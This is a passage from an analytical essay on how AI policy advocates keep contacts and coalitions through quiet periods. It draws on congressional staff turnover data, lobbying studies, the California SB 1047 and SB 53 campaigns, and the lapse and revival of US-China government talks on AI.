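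None of these studies divides the 76% into shares for expertise, other contacts and habit. Still, much of a lobbyist's value survives the loss of even a very important contact. For a group deciding what to maintain, keeping up with the subject during quiet years protects the part of that value that doesn't depend on who holds which post.

### When a member keeps the seat but loses the committee

A contact can lose power without changing jobs. After a party loses many seats in an election, it has to give up places on congressional committees, and it removes some members from them against their will. Political scientists call this committee exile. An exiled member keeps the same office, staff and phone number, but no longer votes on the committee's bills.

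Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, used legislators' exile from committees to find out what campaign donors want. They found that business donors want short-term access to influential legislators. If these donors gave because they liked a member or shared the member's beliefs, exile would make little difference. The abstract of an earlier version (Powell 2014) reports that industries regulated by the committee cut their donations to exiled members and gave to the committee's new members from the opposite party, while partisan donors gave more to the exiles to help them win the next election.

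Business donors thus switched to other politicians on the committee when one left, whereas lobbyists tended to follow the politician to new subjects. Bertrand and her colleagues found that when a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that politician became more likely to work on defence in the next Congress.

An AI governance group works on a fixed subject, so it can't follow an old contact to the agriculture committee. It has to behave more like the business donors and get to know whoever now holds the relevant seat. But dropping the exiled member completely, as a donor might, could be a mistake. Members sometimes return to a committee when their party recovers, and in the meantime they can still sponsor bills, speak to colleagues and introduce the group to their successors. A short call twice a year would probably be enough to maintain the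 relationship.

### How long contacts stay in their posts

If a constant share q of a group's contacts leave their posts each year, the time until half have gone is

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − q)

If a group loses a quarter of its remaining contacts each year (q = 0.25), half are gone in 2.4 years. A half-life is easier to compare with the length of a policy drought than an annual percentage is. If a group expects four quiet years and its contacts have a half-life of two years, it should expect to have about a quarter of them left at the end.

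R Street Institute's *Congressional staff turnover isn’t usually a problem* provides the best long-run figure for Congress. It analyzed pay records for the staff of every House member from 2001 to 2017 and found that, on average, 18.5% of staffers left their office each year. This is about the same as the rate for government as a whole and lower than in almost any private industry. The average includes some bad employers. In Representative Blake Farenthold's office the rate averaged 37%, and in a few offices nearly everyone left within a year.

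House staff turnover later got worse, with 55% more staff leaving in 2021, the year of the attack on the Capitol, than in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *House staff turnover stuck at second worst rate ever*. If 2020 was an average year, about 29% of staff left in 2021, and at that rate half the staff would be gone in about two years. In 2022, the House raised office budgets by 21% and set a minimum salary of $45,000. Retention improved by 8%, but 2022 was still the second-worst year for turnover since at least 2001, according to LegiStorm's *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*.

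The only turnover data for 2025 is an index from LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff. *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* (2026) gives the House a score of 0.72 and the Senate 0.29. LegiStorm weights each departure by salary, so these scores aren't percentages and can't be converted into a half-life, but they suggest that Senate contacts last longer than House contacts.

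A Brookings Institution report followed 68 senior White House staff, and 22 of them had left or been promoted by 15 April 2026, about 15 months into President Trump's second term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* (2026). A Trump official objected that promoted staff still work for the president. This is a good objection from an adviser's perspective, since a promoted contact may become more useful.

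Members of Congress stay in their jobs much longer than their staff do. NPR's *The record-setting pace of retirements from Congress continues, led by Republicans* (2025) reports in an update that by 29 May 2026, 72 of the 535 members had said they would retire or run for another office. That is the second-highest total in a century, but only about 13% of members over a two-year cycle. The count leaves out members who died, resigned or lost.

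| Group | Share leaving | Half-life if that rate continued |
|---|---|---|
| House staff, average for 2001–2017 | 18.5% a year | 3.4 years |
| House staff in Farenthold's office | 37% a year | 1.5 years |
| Senior White House staff, January 2025 to April 2026 | 32% in about 15 months | 2.2 years |
| Members of Congress giving up their seats, 2025–26 | 13% in two years | About 10 years |

A member's ten years in Congress and a staffer's three in the job are connected, because when a member leaves, everyone in their personal office has to find new work. Many staffers will face this in January 2027, when the retiring members leave. An adviser in France has similarly warned that access to ministers' offices may vanish at an election.

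British ministers can change even faster. The technology department, which leads on AI policy, dates from February 2023. Its first two secretaries of state lasted 17 and 14 months (leaving aside a maternity cover), and a third took over in September 2025. British civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, so an adviser who knows both the minister and the officials may still have contacts there after a reshuffle. But officials also move between posts, so someone who handled AI last year may now handle something else.

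Turnover at these rates limits what upkeep can achieve. The opening example assumed that 12 of 100 contacts left their posts each year, but for House staff the historical average is over 18. If familiarity also faded by 10% a year, the group would lose 1 − (0.9 × 0.815), or about 27%, of its House contacts annually. Perfect upkeep would reduce this only to 18.5%, raising the half-life from 2.2 years to 3.4. That gain is worth having, but more frequent contact could not extend the half-life further.

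The calculation counts every departure as a total loss, even though someone who moves to another member's office may be as helpful as before.

### Does turnover make old contacts less valuable?

Strickland tested this over a much longer period than the Senate study. He matched names on lists of US state legislators and lobbyists from around 1949, 1959, 1973, 1989 and 2009 to find former legislators who had become lobbyists. Few states publish lobbyists' incomes, so he measured value by the number of clients. Former legislators had more clients than other lobbyists in all five periods, and more than twice as many by the end of the 1980s.

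In most states this advantage grew over the decades, but it grew more slowly where turnover among legislators was high or rising. A former legislator's contacts are mostly old colleagues, and in those states the colleagues were leaving. The pattern held whichever party controlled the legislature and was strongest in states that had added legislative staff, possibly because staff could also quit and sell their connections.

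The number of clients is a crude measure of value, since one large client may be worth ten small ones. States with high turnover also differ in other ways that Strickland may not have fully controlled for. But his results agree with those of the Senate study, even though he looked at the gradual loss of many colleagues rather than the sudden loss of one boss.

High turnover weakens everyone's contacts, including those of well-funded opponents. Strickland argues that this narrows the gap between groups that can afford to hire former legislators and groups that can't. An AI safety group with few friends in Congress may therefore lose less from an election than a technology company that employs dozens of former aides.

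### Contacts who turn up somewhere else

People who leave one post usually take another, and some of them become more useful there. In 2025, House Republican offices had nearly 75% more staff turnover than Democratic ones, and LegiStorm attributes much of the difference to moves into the executive branch after Trump's election. An adviser who knew those staffers and kept track of where they went lost contacts in Congress but gained them in the administration within a few months.

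In *Lobbyists into Government*, Egerod and McCrain (2023) measured what a lobbyist's move into government is worth to the firm they leave. They followed US lobbying firms from 2001 to 2020 and found 815 lobbyists, from 412 firms, who took government jobs, 610 on congressional staffs and 205 in federal agencies. They compared each firm that gained a former colleague in government with similar firms that hadn't, matching them on their earlier history of such connections.

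A firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, after one of its lobbyists entered government. The increase came from existing clients paying more, not from more clients or lobbyists. Connections to Congress raised revenue by about 40%, compared with about 20% for connections to executive agencies. Connections to Congress also lasted longer.

This 36% gain can't be compared directly with the 24% loss, because the gain is in a whole firm's revenue and the loss is in one lobbyist's. Both studies found that clients pay for a link to someone in office and stop paying when that link is lost.

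More than 35% of the lobbyists who entered government later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those went back to their old firm. So at least one in six of all those who left returned to the same employer, presumably with better contacts. A think tank that loses a good analyst to a ministry might plan for a reasonable chance that the analyst will return.

A former colleague now in government owes loyalty to the public, and an advocacy group that expects favours could embarrass both of them. Egerod and McCrain suggest that lobbyists moving into government may be more worrying than the better-known movement out of it, because former lobbyists then make policy directly. A think tank can still benefit legitimately from an ex-colleague in government who understands its work and will read its papers.

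LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* counts a record 866 members and staffers who went from Congress into lobbying in 2025, and only 125 lobbyists who went to Congress. Those who left Congress can no longer amend bills themselves, but they often know which people to approach. Rocco d'Este, an economist at the University of Sussex, and his co-authors found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10–20% when former officials joined without registering as lobbyists, so contacts keep some commercial value after leaving office. But an AI governance group's former contact may now work for an AI company that opposes the bill the group supports.

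### Passing a contact on to a successor

Either person in a working relationship can change jobs. If House staff and a think tank's advisers both leave at 18.5% a year, the chance that both people in a pair are still in place after a year is 0.815 × 0.815, or 66%. The pair's half-life is 1.7 years, half that of either person alone. A think tank that relies on one adviser's personal contacts can therefore expect to lose them sooner than it would from staffer turnover alone.

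Handover can recover part of this loss. Suppose that half the time, when either person leaves, a successor takes over the relationship well enough to keep it useful. Departures on each side then end 9.25% of relationships a year instead of 18.5%, and the half-life of a relationship rises to about 3.6 years. That is slightly longer than if the adviser never left but every departure by the staffer ended the relationship.

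How often handovers succeed is uncertain. In the Senate study, a former aide's revenue stayed low for at least three years after the senator left, so the connection evidently didn't pass to the new senator. But this is about as hard as handovers get, because a new senator may belong to the other party, usually brings in new aides, and has no reason to ask the previous senator whom to trust.

A committee staffer who leaves for a better job can tell a successor that an adviser is reliable, introduce the two, and pass on a file showing how the adviser helped with the last bill. The adviser's notes can record what the committee chair objected to and what each side promised. Trust is harder to transfer, because the successor hasn't yet seen whether the adviser keeps confidences. The departing staffer's recommendation helps, since in Burt's study of bankers, mutual acquaintances mattered most when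 a relationship was new.

The successor may also need outside help, so a new staffer who inherits a half-finished AI bill may be readier to meet an adviser than the experienced predecessor was. Omar Awan, who worked for more than 22 years in the office that manages the House's administration, told House appropriators in *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026) that the hidden effects of high staff turnover are time spent on training, lost expertise and reduced capacity to legislate. Newly elected members are new to the work too, and experts interviewed for States Newsroom's *Makeover in store for Congress with flood of lawmakers* said that a surge of them could increase lobbyists' influence.

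An organisation can avoid depending on any single handover if several people on each side know each other. Lobbying firms may already benefit from this. Egerod and McCrain point out that when one lobbyist loses a connection and some revenue with it, the firm may lose nothing overall, because other parts of its business can make up the difference. A think tank could get some of the same protection by sending two people to important meetings, so that one remains if the other resigns.

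Knowing several staffers helps too, if they don't all leave together. At the House's average turnover rate, a staffer has a 54% chance of still being in the same office after three years. If a group knows three staffers in different offices and their departures are unrelated, the chance that at least one is still there is 90%. If all three work for the same member and that member loses an election, the chance is close to zero. Staffers on one committee may keep an adviser known there, but a new chair can replace them all in a month. A group that can keep up with only four staffers might do best with two on the committee and two in other offices.

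## How coalitions survive or break up after defeats and political shifts

A coalition can fall apart even if everyone in it keeps their job. Suppose six groups spend a year campaigning for the same AI bill and the governor vetoes it. Their staff may trust one another as much as before, but the weekly call no longer has an agenda. By spring, two groups have moved on to other work, and nobody is sure who still speaks for the rest.

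*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the sociological research, describes coalitions as separate organisations that pool resources to pursue shared goals. Besides friendly ties, the members need a demand they can all endorse and some agreement on who drafts amendments, who recruits supporters and who talks to the other party. They also need a reason to keep meeting, such as a live bill, and they lose that reason if the bill is vetoed.

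Ties formed in a coalition can outlast it and help to start another. Van Dyke and Amos cite research by Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer, which found that past collaborations between organisations and the social connections of five key activists explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the US war in Iraq. So when a coalition stops meeting, a funder can't conclude that everything spent on it is lost.

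### One campaign or many

In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) studied the alliances that organisations formed, or tried and failed to form, for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They call an alliance built around a single protest an *event coalition*, and one whose members keep working together from one campaign to the next an *enduring coalition*.

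Levi and Murphy found that coalitions needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem, but that these were not enough. The organisations' representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to make believable promises to deliver what they had offered and to settle the inevitable disputes.

These are conditions for forming an event coalition, so they are only indirect evidence about survival. But an enduring coalition has to keep meeting these conditions, and a defeat probably doesn't affect each condition equally. The expected benefit falls at once, because pooled effort achieves little when no bill can pass. Promises may become more believable, since a group that made all the phone calls it promised during a losing campaign will probably do so again. If that is right, a defeated coalition can stop operating within weeks and still be fairly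 easy to restart, and a partner who broke a promise during the campaign would do more lasting damage than the veto.

The more closely partners work together, the more they need to agree. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose agreement is enough for an occasional alliance. Their example is the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, which brought together western farmers, who feared big eastern businesses; temperance campaigners, who thought that impure food led to drinking; and a consumers' league, which saw food as part of women's duty to protect the household. Groups that constantly plan and meet together need more common ground, as well as trust and commitment. One interfaith coalition held regular sessions where grassroots supporters questioned its representatives, which helped it last.

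Most coalitions behind AI bills are closer to the event type. Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) advises that coalitions of convenience, whose members need not share many beliefs, suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination. If such a coalition becomes inactive after a vote, it has not necessarily failed. Monthly meetings with nothing to decide would take staff time away from members' own work.

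### How the reasons to cooperate disappear

After a defeat, a demand that seemed achievable can start to look unrealistic, and coalitions often lose funding at about the same time. Suzanne Staggenborg's research on American pro-choice groups, which Van Dyke and Amos review, suggests that supporters give more when they see a chance of victory or a threat of loss, both of which are less common in quiet years.

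Victory can also break up a coalition. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas found that an American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the source of the problem. An AI coalition held together by dislike of one administration could lose much of its membership when a new president took office, whatever that president's views on AI.

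Members also turn to other priorities, and a subject they used to leave alone may start to divide them. In the early 1970s, when feminist organisations didn't often discuss abortion, the anti-abortion group Feminists for Life worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and against domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a prominent issue, Feminists for Life had more and more trouble finding partners, although its own position hadn't changed. A trade union and an AI safety group that both want companies to disclose risks could similarly stop working together if the main debate moved to automation and jobs.

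A coalition can break up after losing one member's support. A network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years, relying largely on support staff and communications that the unions provided. Over that time, members began to back one another on issues where they had previously taken no position. The network collapsed after the unions' support declined, though ideological differences and poor communication also contributed. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money, and when a group closes, its partners lose whatever work it did for them.

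A coalition can hurt its members politically when their allies are unpopular or have suspect motives. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, gives several examples. AI safety advocates in Europe mainly wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. When the whole act was endangered at the last minute, they ended up defending it alongside a broad civil-society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed an AI safety bill, and opponents could easily say that the union only wanted to slow the adoption of AI. When safety advocates supported testing rules that leading AI developers liked, critics accused them of helping those companies capture their regulators.

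Allies can reduce this risk by staying apart in public. *Foul Weather Friends* describes a deliberately limited alliance between Idaho's education workers' union and a community group, which defeated three education measures in 2011–12. Staying separate partly protected each organisation from arguments aimed at the other, and made the partnership easier to enter. An AI safety group could similarly agree with a union on the wording of a clause without signing a joint letter.

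Coalitions also differ in how many members they can lose and keep working. Suppose three organisations lead a campaign, and each has an 80% chance of still working on the subject a year later. If the campaign needs all three, its chance of surviving the year is 0.8³, or 51%. If any two can run it, the chance is 90%. Both figures assume the organisations would leave for unrelated reasons, but a funder who supports all three could end the campaign by changing its strategy. A coalition is safer if at least two members can do each essential job and the members don't all depend on the same grant.

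### A small party between two mass movements

The sociologist Verta Taylor studied a much longer quiet period in *Social Movement Continuity* (1989). The Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in 1920, and a mass women's movement reappeared in the 1960s. In between, and especially after 1945, the press denounced feminism, and a widely quoted 1947 book called feminists severe neurotics. The National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for the vote, carried on and was the only group that still called itself feminist. Taylor calls an organisation like this an *abeyance structure*, meaning one that keeps a movement going when the movement can't recruit or win much.

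The party did this with very few people. It had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952. The number it listed as active fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952, a loss of about 20% a year. That happens to match the δ in the opening examples, though some of these women left because of internal quarrels.

In Taylor's account, an abeyance structure passes on a network of activists, a set of goals and tactics, and a sense of shared identity. Members of the National Woman's Party were crucial in persuading President Kennedy to set up a commission on the status of women in 1961 and in getting Congress to include sex in the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. When the National Organization for Women started two years later, four of the ten people who signed its statement of purpose belonged to the older party. The new movement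 took up the Equal Rights Amendment, which the party had promoted since 1923, and the movement's lobbyists met at the party's Washington headquarters during the 1970s.

The party's leaders preferred to keep it a small elite, and it lost members in 1947 and 1953 in disputes over whether to expand. One group of critics complained that Alice Paul, the party's dominant figure, treated her own circle as superior and everyone else as common folk. The remaining members were mostly white, well educated, comfortably off and ageing, with few links to Black or working-class women. They could give the later movement founders, a demand and a building, but their narrow base meant that most of its recruits had to come from elsewhere.

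Exclusiveness may also have helped the party to survive, since women who stayed in it through the 1950s needed little encouragement. Taylor's study can't show how much this helped. It follows one organisation in a movement that did revive, and sociologists would be much less likely to study a party that kept 200 loyal members but whose movement never revived. Still, the case suggests that a small committed group can keep knowledge and demands alive with fairly few resources, but may lose the breadth of support needed to pass a law.

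### Who stays on which side for a decade

Political scientists have studied long policy disputes through the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier proposed in 1988 to explain policy change over a decade or more. In *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, Weible and Ingold define advocacy coalitions as alliances of people around a shared policy goal. Members have similar worldviews and may include officials, researchers and journalists as well as campaigners.

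The framework predicts that when a dispute is about basic beliefs, the line-up of allies and opponents will stay fairly stable for about ten years. People rarely change their minds about how serious a problem is or whether government should act on it, but they bargain more readily over details, such as the size of a fine.

Later research has found coalitions more varied and changeable than this. Van Dyke and Amos cite a 1991 study by Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, which found that American lobbying coalitions constantly adapted to changes in elections, resources and the political climate. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that most of the framework's hypotheses are relatively trivial and have little empirical confirmation. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) suggests that people often join a coalition because of emotional bonds, sometimes before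 their beliefs match, and that these bonds can hold it together for a long time. It proposes ways to measure these bonds, which may lead to evidence of their effect.

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as stability. Someone who holds the same opinion for ten years looks stable in a study of beliefs, even if they stopped coming to meetings in the second year. Stable beliefs help predict who would join a new campaign if someone asked, but they don't show that the old coalition still works. Opponents also have stable beliefs and may be just as ready to come back.

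### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Technology industry groups fought it, and several federal politicians from California, including Nancy Pelosi, shared their concerns, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. The legislature passed the bill with broad support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, an AI safety bill also by Wiener.

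In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors again, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

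Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the coalition lost less than the change of organisations suggests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on SB 53 at Encode. When SB 53 became law, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described it as the end of a "multi-year campaign".

The demand changed much more than the people did.

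| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take precautions against critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| New regulator | A state board | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |
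| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first offence would have been about $10 million or more, at least ten times SB 53's. An earlier version of SB 53 also set a $10 million maximum and required audits from 2030. Wiener dropped both over the summer to reduce opposition, and raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

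The computing cluster, CalCompute, survived every round of cuts, which probably helped keep the coalition together. As in the clean food campaign, the partners had different reasons for supporting the same measure. Economic Security Project (2025), whose affiliate sponsored both bills, gave the cluster about as much prominence as the transparency rules when it announced the new law. More than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations wrote to Newsom that similar guardrails on social media could have protected children, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

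The coalition also had a bill to support for most of the year after its defeat. In his veto message Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he then convened a working group on the most advanced models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. SB 53 started in early 2025 with only the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. The working group reported in June, and on 9 July Wiener announced amendments that drew on its recommendations (Encode AI, 2025). California shows that advocates can recover quickly from a veto when the governor asks for another attempt, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would have managed through four years of indifference.

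### Was the policy window too small?

Leicht published his assessment about two months after the veto, when the outlook for AI safety laws was poor. He argued that the policy window that opened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Advocates had asked for rules on dangers that mostly didn't exist yet, so the costs would come immediately and the benefits later. He thought some had also damaged their credibility by making AI-assisted biological attacks sound more imminent than later evidence suggested.

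He worried most about SB 1047's critics, who now knew one another and had practised their arguments. He expected them to return "at a moment's notice" and be more effective. The Advocacy Coalition Framework would predict something similar about opponents. He also doubted that the campaigns had made truly comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

Some of them did return to oppose SB 53, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Three other business associations said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Calvin told Transformer in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. But the law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the leading AI companies didn't publicly oppose the bill. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. Meta, which had opposed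 SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. OpenAI was less friendly and asked Newsom to exempt companies that had accepted certain European or federal commitments.

The opposition split because the new bill required less, and some opponents could accept it. The companies probably hadn't changed their basic beliefs about regulation in a year. Wiener had moved from liability to transparency, and eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that he said the new bill would make the large companies' voluntary safety commitments enforceable. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up much less under a bill like that.

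Other states followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original bill differed markedly from California's law, with fines of up to $30 million, but by March 2026 the amendment had brought it largely into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois went further in 2026, becoming the first state to require third-party safety audits, a requirement Wiener had dropped in California. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the legislators behind the three states' laws have since signed a joint letter calling for an independently verified agreement among AI companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

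Leicht was therefore too pessimistic about how much damage the first defeat had done. But these laws don't refute his claim about comprehensive legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that says it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. The company could also drop a commitment later by publishing a new version. Leicht also expected medium-sized harms to draw attention to AI risk with or without an early campaign, and the cyber incidents that revived interest in Congress in 2026 fit this view.

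It is harder to say whether advocates should have waited, as he suggests they might have, because one state's experience can't settle the question. If they had never pushed SB 1047, Newsom would not have followed a veto with a working group, and Wiener would have had no earlier bill to cut down. But a more modest bill in 2024 might have produced the same law a year sooner, with fewer enemies.

Leicht would have put more of the effort into government AI safety institutes, which meet less resistance than binding rules and can build credibility before the next policy window. He recognised that the American institute's link to President Biden's executive order on AI made it vulnerable. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test AI models.

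## Government channels that went silent and were reopened

An adviser can revive an old contact by writing to them, but an official usually needs permission from above to talk to another government, and a leader can withdraw it overnight. On 5 August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States in one announcement. The two countries held their first official meeting on AI in May 2024 and didn't hold another for 28 months, although neither government announced that the talks were over.

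### The parts of an official channel

A channel between governments starts when leaders authorise their officials to discuss a subject with the other side. Each government then names the officials who will do it, so that the other knows whom to contact. They need an agenda and procedures, such as how often to meet, who chairs the meetings, and how to reach each other at night. If the talks last, the officials may also get used to speaking candidly, as they learn that they can admit to not understanding an incident, or to having caused it, without the other side using the admission against them.

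When a government suspends a channel, officials lose authorisation to use it immediately, but the other parts of the channel decay at different speeds. Written procedures can survive for decades. The named officials stay in their posts for a while, and when they move on, the channel loses their habit of speaking candidly with each other. An agenda goes out of date as its subject changes, which happens very quickly in AI.

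Outsiders can maintain some of these parts, but they can't supply authorisation, which Chinese participants in particular need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2026 that even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

### One meeting in Geneva

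At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project, so Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares it to setting up a table. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

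The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a mismatch in which American technical experts faced Chinese political officials and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

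The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* argues that the Americans were generalists too, because neither government had an institution with both the technical ability to assess the most advanced models and some authority over them. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the two governments can fix the problem by choosing their delegations more carefully, but if the Asia Society is right, they have to build new institutions first, which will take much longer.

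Biden and Xi did reach one understanding afterwards, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for the policy, and the two countries negotiated only when and how to announce it.

### How the channel lapsed

The two governments had agreed in principle to a second round, but it never took place. An official from the outgoing administration remembers advising Trump's team to continue the dialogue and finding them not "particularly interested in it", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials from both countries continued to argue about AI chips and export controls but had no regular meeting about the risks of AI itself.

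The Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on how the talks were staffed. They depended on a few people in the White House and a special envoy at the State Department, whose position ended when the president changed. The American AI safety institute continued through the same transition under a new name, probably in part because it had permanent staff and companies that wanted to work with it. But an administration that wanted to talk to China could have quickly appointed another envoy, so indifference must also have played a large part.

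### From Mythos to a new agreement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the dialogue. American and Chinese officials, both alarmed, quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

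Trump arrived at the Great Hall of the People on 14 May, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that the two had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on while the countries were competing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors.

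The first meeting took another four months. The Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the delegations to do little more than agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

US and Chinese economic officials discussed an AI channel on Sunday 20 September, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither side presented them as a second round of the Geneva talks.

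Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the same two things, but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

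Wu (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But some experts thought it important that the two powers were setting up groups that could stop problems from escalating.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech about the coming talks in Shenzhen. The US and China were to share methods of testing AI models there and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements a week later still didn't explain who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning.

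Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters account of the interview, mentions neither a separate session of the AI Dialogue nor a working alert line.

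It is therefore unclear whether the delegations met as planned. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026), still described the next round as set for that month. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

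The understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it applies the same principle. A principle that two governments have stated publicly can apparently outlast the channel meant to develop it. Such a principle needs no upkeep, but it doesn't specify what an officer should do when a warning arrives.

The new talks have already survived one shock. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

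### New officials and a partly new agenda

Between the Geneva talks and 2026, responsibility for the dialogue moved from the National Security Council and State Department to the Treasury, and from China's foreign ministry to its trade negotiators. An adviser who had kept in touch with the Geneva delegates during the gap would have known how the last meeting went, but would have had to make new contacts at the Treasury and among China's trade negotiators.

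Two subjects from the 2024 talks, the risks of AI and China's complaints about export controls, are still on the agenda. Warnings about incidents and the danger of non-state actors obtaining powerful models are much more prominent than before. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks altogether, which may be difficult when the same officials negotiate over trade.

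Adding AI to the trade consultations avoided the need to build a new channel, because the consultations already had a schedule, senior officials and the attention of both presidents. But the Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies with a stake in AI. The American centre that tests advanced models has no power over their release. Its Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes that doesn't itself test models, although several of its members do. The Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least one to two years.

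### Did unofficial talks help?

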